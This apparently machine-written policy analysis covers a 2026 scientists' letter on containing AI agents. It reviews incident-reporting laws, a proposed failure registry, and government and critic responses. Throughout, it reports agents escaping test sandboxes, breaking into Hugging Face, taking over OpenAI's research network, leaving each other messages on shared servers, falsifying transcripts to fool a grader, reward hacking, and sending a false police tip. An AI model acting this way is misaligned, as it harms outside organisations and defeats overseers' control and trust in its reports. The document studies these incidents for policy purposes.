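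Trump and President Xi Jinping did agree on something smaller in late September. Their governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The official American and Chinese statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". The two governments promised to exchange views but not to adopt common standards, and it is unclear whether they have since discussed containment.

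In public, Xi has been closer to the scientists' position. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts his statement that AI must develop under human control with Trump's repeated dismissal of fears that it could threaten humanity. Xi's statement is too general to bind any Chinese developer, but China does not oppose international AI institutions in principle. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai.

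Deciding who leads the body may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the idea of common standards. Axios reports that Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman all want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* expresses doubt that China would heed an American standards body, and the US government would probably be just as reluctant to follow one in Shanghai. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while maintaining its export controls. This combination may be defensible, but it would require China to cooperate with a country that is trying to limit its access to advanced chips.

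Whether the United States and China must both join depends on what the body is for. Scher and colleagues consider both essential to a halt in AI development, because a US pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Containment standards would still help if only one country adopted them, because Hugging Face is safer from American developers' tests when those tests are properly isolated, whatever Chinese developers do. In aviation, ICAO is a somewhat encouraging precedent, since it worked for more than two decades before the Soviet Union joined in 1970.

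US membership matters more than China's at the start, because the companies behind the best-known breaches of 2026 are all American. That may be as much because American companies disclose breaches more openly as because they contain their models less well, so China's absence would still leave a serious gap. Chinese developers also publish the strongest downloadable models, which anyone can run without following a standard.

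Both governments have selfish reasons to adopt good containment. OpenAI's agents took over part of its own research network, and neither country wants its leading developers to lose control of their systems or secrets. Inspection and disclosure would be much harder to accept. A detailed account of how a model escaped could reveal what it can do and how to attack its developer. Both countries' security services also have reasons to use cyber-capable models and would almost certainly want an exemption. The scientists don't say whether their standards would apply to government agencies.

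For these reasons, the two countries are more likely to adopt similar technical rules separately than to join a new organization soon. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends using the bilateral dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. Containment might be an easier first subject, because closing an unintended internet connection would not slow either side's research much. The G20 is another possible route. Both countries are members, and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the group.

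## The proposed registry of containment failures

The third recommendation in *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* would require organizations to report containment failures to the proposed international body, and would require that the incidents eventually become public, for both learning and accountability.

These aims can conflict. A researcher studying how agents escape wants candid reports of many failures, including small ones, and often doesn't need the company's name. Anyone who wants to hold the company responsible needs its name and evidence of fault. If a report can lead to a fine or a lawsuit, the company has a reason to write it cautiously, or to avoid looking for failures it would have to report.

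OpenAI's experience illustrates the risk. In August, it conceded in a technical report that it had missed early signs of the Hugging Face breach. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, claiming that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). He might well have sued without the report, because the breach was already public and he had opened an investigation. But a lawyer at another developer could now reasonably advise against publishing so much.

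### How aviation separates learning from blame

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its staff remove identifying details, then add the reports to a public database. The FAA does not use the reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in another way, it generally waives the penalty for a person who broke the rule by accident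 and reported it to NASA within ten days.

This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and publishes its findings with the airline's name. Federal law bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, but victims can sue using other evidence.

The AI registry could make a similar distinction. If an agent entered an outsider's system, the registry would name the developer. If the developer stopped the agent first, the registry would keep the report confidential and publish an anonymous version. OpenAI staff noticed in late May that an agent was using the package server as a message board. A confidential report at that point would have given other developers about six weeks to check their own package servers before the attack on Hugging Face.

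Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots might have sent a given report to NASA, but only a few companies could have run a test with tens of thousands of agents. NASA's reports come from individuals, and the AI registry would likewise need to accept reports from staff as well as their employers, because an engineer may want to report a near miss that the company would rather not disclose.

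### Reporting duties that already exist

Several existing laws require AI developers or victims of cyberattacks to report incidents:

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing automatically |
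| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | Anonymized summaries from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same developers | The same | 72 hours after the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority | Anonymized summaries from 2028 |
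| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | Many larger companies in critical sectors, including information technology | A substantial cyber incident affecting the company | 72 hours | The cyber security agency CISA | Anonymized summaries |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules | Companies with publicly traded shares | A cyber incident affecting the company that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it matters | The SEC | The filing itself |

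The EU, California and SEC rules were in force in December 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but companies have no duty to report until CISA's detailed rule takes effect. CISA postponed that rule from October 2025 to May 2026, and it is unclear whether the rule was in force by December.

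The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, which include death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's draft guidance on this definition (2025) expressly leaves out incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk, the category that covers the leading models.

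The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more specific. Companies can sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories have two days to send a first report if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

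The Commission has tried to make reporting less risky by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, The Next Web reported.

**California and New York.** The two states define a critical safety incident identically, as does Illinois in its SB 315, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists four kinds:

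- someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

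A report can be very short. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the law, California's form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the company was using the model internally. The state exempts these reports from public records requests. California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the state's emergency office to send the legislature and governor an anonymized summary every year, with the first due on 1 January 2027.

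New York's rules are similar apart from the shorter deadline. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) also exempts reports from disclosure and requires an annual summary. Neither state's summary can show the public which developer had an incident, so both systems help officials learn from incidents more than they help the public hold developers accountable.

Two sets of US cyber-incident rules, CIRCIA and the SEC's, are meant for companies whose own systems are attacked. They fit poorly when a developer's agent attacks someone else, because the victim may have to report the attack while the developer does not. CIRCIA generally bars regulators from using a company's report to punish it and courts from accepting the report as evidence. The SEC rules are designed mainly for accountability to investors, so filings are public, although the attorney general can delay them for national security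 or public safety.

### The Hugging Face breach under each rule

The table below shows how these rules would apply to the July breach, assuming that OpenAI learned on 21 July, the day it told the public, that it was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. The company learned somewhat earlier, so its real deadlines would have been earlier too. The CIRCIA deadlines run instead from the day each company noticed the attack on its own systems.

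| Rule | Would anyone have had to report? | To whom and by when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Probably OpenAI | The AI Office, by 26 July |
| SB 53 | No, according to California officials | If it had applied, the Office of Emergency Services, by 5 August |
| RAISE Act | No, because it was not in force | If it had been in force and applied, the new state office, by 24 July |
| CIRCIA, if its rule had been in force | Possibly Hugging Face for the break-in and OpenAI for the attack on its own network | CISA, by about 16 July for Hugging Face, which caught the break-in on 13 July, and about 22 July for OpenAI, which received an alert about its own network on 19 July |
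| SEC rules | No, because neither company had publicly traded shares | If OpenAI had been listed and judged the attack on its network important to investors on 21 July, the SEC, by 27 July |
| The scientists' registry | Yes, though the letter does not specify who | The international body, with no deadline |

According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), the breach was reportable in Europe, but future breaches may not be. The five-day deadline for reporting it would have passed a week before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. It is unclear whether OpenAI filed a report.

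Two other cases show how little the public can learn from the EU system. OpenAI filed a report about the German wiki that its agents had used as a message board, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The agents took over the wiki in the spring, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when OpenAI sent the report, so outsiders cannot judge whether it reported the incident "without undue delay". In the "RubyGems" incident, OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office but had not filed a formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

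Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the three kinds of incident that require harm and leaves only the kind that involves deception. Arnold and Llerena considered it possible that the agents had deceived OpenAI, but noted that ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not to elicit deception. They thought a material increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest element to show.

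Both assessments came before the METR and Redwood investigation found that agents had falsified entries in their transcripts. That finding strengthens the argument for deception, although the agents were apparently trying to deceive an automated grader. It is much weaker evidence of an increased risk of mass deaths. The state's reading of the law is therefore still reasonable, but it also shows how poorly the definition fits containment failures.

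An earlier version of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, had a definition of "safety incident" that would have fitted the agents' attack better. It included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The attack involved both, and the definition did not require anyone to have been hurt. OpenAI could still have disputed the evidence of increased risk.

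The public learned far more from Hugging Face, OpenAI and the outside investigators than it would have from disclosures under any of these laws, partly because Hugging Face detected the attack and chose to make it public. If it had done neither, officials might have learned of the breach only through a mandatory report.

### Voluntary databases

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that collects cases mainly from news reports. The OECD has also published a common framework for describing incidents. The law firm Freshfields says the European Commission is trying to align its own incident monitoring with the OECD's. Shared terms would make it easier for the scientists' registry to combine reports from different countries.

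A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone. Editors review the submissions and link each incident to published accounts. Both databases are open to the public, so they are useful for finding patterns across known cases.

Neither can compel a company to report, and both depend heavily on information that is already public. They could not have listed Google's May breaches until *The Wall Street Journal* revealed them in September. They also record many kinds of harm, such as biased decisions and faked videos, so only a small part of either would be relevant to a researcher studying sandboxes.

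### What the existing rules miss

Near misses are the largest gap in current reporting. California's reporting trigger would not have covered the first signs of trouble at OpenAI in May, or Anthropic's test environments that were open to the internet but led to no break-in. The OECD separately classifies events that could plausibly have caused harm as "hazards", but its monitor cannot list a near miss that a company does not disclose. Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting should depend on whether an event would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. For learning from failures, that is a better test than the amount of damage, though companies would need examples to apply it consistently.

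Unreleased models are another gap, but the laws differ on how they treat them. SB 53 already covers some incidents during internal use, and large developers must normally send the state a quarterly summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from that use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. In July, the obstacle was the definition of an incident, not that most of the agents ran on an unreleased model.

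A more basic problem in the EU is that its Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some of the agents in July used GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, but if a future breach involved only a research model, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers already dispute how far the Act reaches.

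OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53, its AI safety law, to models in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's proposed definition of a serious incident, "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face breach and several of Anthropic's incidents. It would probably not cover the takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster, because no third party was involved, or the false tip that Claude sent to Philadelphia's police, because it bypassed no security controls.

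The laws on AI incidents also bind only developers. Irregular built the environments in which eight of the breaches began, and AISI ran its own tests in July, but neither trains frontier models. The letter's wording is broad enough to include testers. Their reports would sometimes reveal a fault sooner, and could show that several developers were using the same faulty environment.

Reports go to separate offices in Brussels, California and New York, none of which has to publish individual cases. California may pass reports to the federal government, and New York may share them with other government bodies. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU Act allows the Commission to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. The body the scientists propose could collect reports from all three offices only if each government agreed to pass them on.

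### What a useful entry would contain

Other developers would have learned almost nothing from a two-line summary of the Hugging Face breach. They needed to know how the sandbox worked, what the agents had been told to do and which safeguards were off. For accountability, the public also needed to know whether there had been earlier warnings, how quickly staff responded and when they told the victim. Arnold and Llerena raised nearly all of these questions in July, and also asked when OpenAI planned to resume testing and under what protections.

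An entry should also record how many similar runs ended without trouble. One break-in in 100 runs suggests a much more common problem than one in 100,000.

Some of these details could help attackers. A flaw in a package server might exist at hundreds of other organizations, and a transcript may contain working attack commands or the victim's passwords. The registry could publish different parts of an entry at different times, for example:

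| Part of the entry | When to publish | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, dates and type of failure | Within a week for a break-in; without the developer's name for a near miss | Others can look for the same problem |
| Instructions, safeguards and number of runs | Within about two months | Researchers need these to judge how likely a repeat is, and they help attackers little |
| Earlier warnings, response times and when the victim learned of the attack | Within about two months for a break-in | The public needs these to judge the developer |
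| The exact route out of the sandbox | After a fix, or after a fixed deadline | Other organizations may have the same flaw |
| Full transcripts and working attack code | To vetted researchers only | The risk may remain after the incident is over |

### Delayed publication

Security researchers have long faced the same problem with software flaws, and they usually handle it by telling the maker privately and setting a date for publication. Publishing a flaw at once means attackers can use it before the maker has a fix. If researchers wait indefinitely, the maker may never fix it, and users don't know they are at risk.

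Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw. If they succeed, it normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. It shortens the deadline to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Since July 2025, the team has also announced each discovery within about a week of telling the maker. The announcement includes the product's name and the deadline, but no technical details.

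The scientists could replace "eventually" with a similar timetable. Arnold and Llerena suggest much the same for reports to governments. If a full report would distract staff from stopping the incident, a simple notice would come first and the details later. Ninety days would be a generous limit for a full account. OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after admitting responsibility, and Anthropic published its longer assessment about seven weeks after finding its first three breaches. The early notice would have made more difference. Irregular says it told the affected AI companies in late July, so Google would have had to acknowledge its breaches in early August rather than mid-September.

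The comparison with software has limits. A software maker can usually fix a flaw with an update, and publishing the flaw is then fairly safe for users who have installed the update. A model's tendency to look for ways around its restrictions has no such fix, so waiting 90 days won't remove it. The registry should therefore quickly publish how agents behaved, even if it withholds the exact flaw they used. For example, other testers could have watched for agents leaving one another messages on a shared server without knowing how OpenAI's agents took over the one they used.

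An AI agent with internet access could search a public registry for escape routes, just as the agents in July searched the ExploitGym paper for clues about the grader. That is a reason to withhold the technical details for longer than usual. The unpublished part of the registry would be a valuable target for hackers and agents until developers had fixed the flaws, so the body would have good reason to keep it on an air-gapped system.

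## How governments, critics and the press responded

News searches up to early December 2026 found no reply to the scientists' letter from any government or from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Google. The searches covered the letter's web address, reactions to the letter and critics of its air-gap default, and found only press coverage. They did not check each government and company individually, so they may have missed a reply.

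A lack of response would not be surprising, because the scientists addressed organizations in general, named no company and set no deadline. Senator Josh Hawley's September questions to OpenAI were much harder to ignore because they were directed at one company and came with a deadline.

Several officials commented on the same problems in the days before the letter. Reuters mentioned two of these statements in its article about the letter, and a hurried reader could easily mistake them for replies.

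### The European Union

On 9 October, four days before the letter, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act could deal with the risks from rogue AI systems. She said the Act covered a model's entire lifecycle, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). She rejected complaints that the Act was already outdated, saying lawmakers had required risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring. A panel of 60 scientists would also advise the regulators.

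The European Commission had asked more than 30 AI companies about their safety and security measures in late August, and Virkkunen was assessing their answers. Reuters reported that the Commission had not identified the companies, but Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic in another interview, covered in InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для ШІ* (2026). According to both articles, the Commission also questioned Chinese companies.

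Her claim about the entire lifecycle is the weakest part of the argument, because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and most of the summer's breaches happened during tests. Soares (2026) reported in September, in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that legal experts were questioning how far the regulators' powers extended. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Soares that current safeguards against AI threats were "entirely inadequate".

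Enforcement was also largely untried. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism within Europe that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources. The day after the letter, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered the Act's first test, which concerned the breaches rather than the letter.

Virkkunen thought international rules were still needed alongside European law. Uuk reports that she promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite US resistance, and that the EU had backed a proposal led by Finland and Norway for a body to monitor AI safety. In the interview that InternetUA covered, she cited agents that had left their test sandboxes and warned that competition was pushing companies to sell products they had not tested enough. She expected the countries that now oppose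 regulation to reconsider fairly soon.

She therefore largely agreed with the scientists that international standards are needed. They differ more on disclosure, because the scientists want every containment failure to become public eventually, while nothing is published automatically under the EU's rules.

### The United States and Britain

In September, the White House wanted the US to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested them, "because they're American companies" (quoted in Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). On 11 October, *The Telegraph* reported that the administration had changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by *The Straits Times*, describes the original decision as a request to the companies, but Reuters called it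 a "block" two days later. Companies could have refused a request, though few would want to offend the administration.

The reversal came two days before the letter and dealt with a different problem. It allows AISI to test a model for dangerous abilities before its public release, whereas the scientists were worried about what a model might do to outsiders during such tests. Early access also increases the need for containment because it puts unreleased models into one more test environment, and AISI's own tests in July had shown the danger.

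A less noticed American statement was much closer to the letter. President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, The Straits Times reports. The White House accord, signed ten days earlier, did not require this. But the newspaper does not mention a recipient for the reports, a deadline, a penalty or a plan to publish them, so it is unclear how much the statement adds to the voluntary accord.

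Also on 11 October, the British government was preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Britain had not joined the 21 countries that asked UN members in September to consider an international body, so a public call for regulation would bring it closer to their position and the scientists'.

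### Canada

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, appears in much of the coverage, but his remarks predate the letter. The Canadian Press ended its story on the letter with one comment he made in September about his talks with G7 counterparts on the proposed "technology stability board".

Nichols suggested that the scientists' solution "may already be in the works" because of Solomon's board. That connection is the journalist's own. Solomon called for quick action again on 3 December, but he had already been promoting the board for more than two months, so this is weak evidence that the letter influenced him.

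### Yann LeCun's argument

The best-known critic in the coverage is Yann LeCun, who did not sign the letter. He has left Meta and now chairs a startup, AMI Labs, although Reuters still describes him as being at Meta.

In an interview 12 days before the letter, LeCun said the agents involved in the breaches were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed the sandboxes meant to hold them, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". He considered the incidents "totally preventable" and thought that many AI laboratories lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had expressed a similar view in September, calling the Hugging Face breach the "responsibility of OpenAI management".

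The day before the letter, LeCun told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학* (박, 2026), he said current AI was not clever enough to control humanity, and that developers could fine-tune language models to avoid dangerous answers. He also expected AI to improve gradually in many fields rather than leap suddenly to a superhuman system.

His positions and the scientists' overlap more than the press coverage suggests:

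| Question | LeCun | The letter |
|---|---|---|
| Were the sandboxes good enough? | No | No |
| Could better engineering have prevented the breaches? | Yes | Yes, on one of the two views it describes |
| Is more alignment research needed? | Existing fine-tuning can prevent dangerous answers | Yes |
| Will worse incidents follow? | He has "zero concerns" about the recent ones | Yes, unless organizations change their practices immediately |
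| Should AI development slow down? | No | Not discussed |
| Could AI wipe out humanity? | He is not worried "at all" | Not discussed |

The last two rows explain most of the apparent conflict. LeCun was arguing with people such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who have warned of catastrophe and called for a slower pace. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* makes neither argument, so someone who shared all of LeCun's views on extinction could still have signed it. It also concedes that the breaches could be seen as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", which is nearly what LeCun had said.

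### Were the breaches only engineering failures?

LeCun's description of the sandboxes is largely right. Irregular's test environments had internet connections left open by mistake, and OpenAI's sandbox relied on a package server that was online.

His claim that the agents did exactly what people had asked is harder to defend. It fits some of Anthropic's cases fairly well, because the prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. But nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and some of those agents recognized that the attack was out of bounds. The attempted hack of a Department of Education website apparently happened during ordinary web research.

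OpenAI explains the breach by saying that the agents were asked to get a good score and did whatever produced one. The company calls this reward hacking, a failure of alignment. LeCun might offer the same explanation in reply, in which case he and the alignment researchers would agree about what happened and disagree about whether to call it obedience.

The more important disagreement is over whether engineering alone would be enough. An air gap would not work for an agent that needs the web for its job, as the agents on government websites apparently did. Engineers could limit which sites such an agent visits and how many requests it sends, but they cannot list every harmful thing it might do on a permitted site. They therefore also need some confidence in its behavior, which LeCun's remedy does not provide and the scientists hope to gain through alignment research.

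In Seoul, he also said that current AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. His reassurances therefore did not cover the skill that worries the scientists, which is finding and exploiting flaws in software.

He added that, with suitable safety standards, developing AI was safer than building jet aircraft. Much of aviation's safety comes from mandatory standards and from investigators who publish what went wrong after a crash, so the comparison is a good argument for the standards and public record of failures that the scientists proposed.

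Two headlines on the Fortune interview, Forlini's own and Constantin's in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (2026), emphasized LeCun's insult to Amodei more than his point about sandboxes. That is a pity, because that point is his strongest and the most relevant to the letter.

### Security researchers on the air gap

The searches found no named security researcher who had criticized the air-gap default after the letter appeared, and no detailed defence of it. David Lie, who helped draft the letter, told Nichols only that he and his colleagues hoped it "would improve the situation". Security specialists such as Dan Boneh and Lorrie Cranor supported the default by signing, but we can't tell from their signatures why they think its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

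In July, cybersecurity experts had already told Alspach that air-gapped test environments might be essential for models with the strongest hacking skills. Their view supports air-gapping by default only during testing. The scientists also called for it during development and deployment, where the main objection, that defenders need connected models, is much stronger.

The letter's attempt to satisfy both security and alignment researchers also had a precedent. A month earlier, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had offered what they called a middle ground between the two communities. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they write that AI safety researchers largely treated the breaches as a crisis for alignment, and that those researchers expect alignment to become harder as agents learn to reason covertly.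 If agents do learn this, monitors that read a model's reasoning will become less reliable, and containment will matter more.

Security expert Bruce Schneier raised a different worry on 9 November in a CyberScoop essay, *AI doesn’t have to go rogue to break the world* (2026). He argued that the biggest threat may be machines that do exactly what people ask, by finding loopholes in anything from software to tax law. Schneier was alarmed by the kind of obedience in AI agents that LeCun found reassuring.

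An air gap offers little protection against Schneier's kind of hacking. If a company asks an offline model to find a loophole in the tax code, an employee can read the answer and act on it. This can cause harm even if neither the sandbox nor the model fails.

### What the headlines emphasized

Of nine headlines on the letter, four mentioned the demand for an international body: those of Reuters, Nichols, the French site Developpez.com and The News International, in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026). Three mentioned disconnection from the internet, and none mentioned the duty to report containment failures.

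The News International used the word "oversight". It is milder than Nichols' "regulator" or Reuters' "enforce", but it still suggests that somebody would supervise the companies, which the scientists did not propose.

Landymore made the boldest claim about the models themselves, with a headline saying that scientists had declared AI models "So Out of Control" that they need air gaps "for the Safety of Us All". The scientists wrote that people have a "currently limited ability to predict" whether a connected model will cause a security failure. This is a claim about human knowledge, and it could be true even if most models behave well most of the time. The headline also leaves out the letter's restriction to cyber-capable models.

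The Canadian Press stayed closest to the letter's text, leading with the warning that more damaging incidents would follow unless practices changed. The Russian site Lifehacker said in its headline that the scientists wanted powerful neural networks locked in sandboxes. This was also a fairly accurate account of the demand for containment, although "powerful" is broader than "cyber-capable".

The article below that headline is less careful. In *«Крёстные отцы ИИ» и 400 учёных потребовали запереть мощные нейросети в «песочницах»*, Вильтовский writes that models should stay isolated until someone proves them safe, the same invented condition as in the dpa-AFX headline. He also writes that LeCun "refused" to sign, but Reuters reported only that LeCun did not sign, which doesn't show that anyone asked him.

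### What the articles left out

The articles themselves covered more of the letter than the headlines, but each made a different selection:

| Article | Air gap | International body | Record of failures | More safety research | Rule for all connected models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The Canadian Press | Yes, but not as a default | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nichols | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
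| Вильтовский | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Nichols did not mention the scientists' request for air gaps, and The Canadian Press left out their call for companies to report their failures.

All four left out the rule that a connected model's permitted actions should match how well people can predict its behavior, though Europa Press included it. The rule is harder to explain than unplugging a machine, and it has no obvious headline. But the press largely neglected the letter's broadest demand, which applies to every AI model with an internet connection, including the ones that most readers use.

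Some coverage also linked the letter to the debate about human extinction. Вильтовский wrote under his headline that some experts think AI could destroy humanity by the end of the decade, and Reuters contrasted LeCun's view of the breaches with "existential risks from AI". The link is understandable, since Hinton and Bengio are famous and have given such warnings elsewhere. But it makes a fairly modest request about test machines look like part of a much larger and more divisive campaign.

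### Did the letter influence later policy?

The searches found no bill, hearing or company policy that cites the letter. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the searches were not aimed at such citations and news coverage often misses legislative records and company documents.

Several later measures were in line with what the scientists wanted. OpenAI described its offline training and test environments on 23 October, and the Australian Signals Directorate published guidance on AI testing environments on 12 November. Both were probably under way before the letter. OpenAI had announced stricter isolation in August, and a government agency would normally need more than a month to write and approve technical guidance. Anthropic had cut off its internal evaluations four days before the scientists published their letter.

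The Canadian guidance of 4 December is the most plausible case of the letter's influence, because it addresses the same problem as the letter's second recommendation and some signatories probably helped write it. But those researchers may have brought the same ideas to both documents. A citation in the guidance, or an account from someone who helped write it, would be better evidence of influence than the timing.
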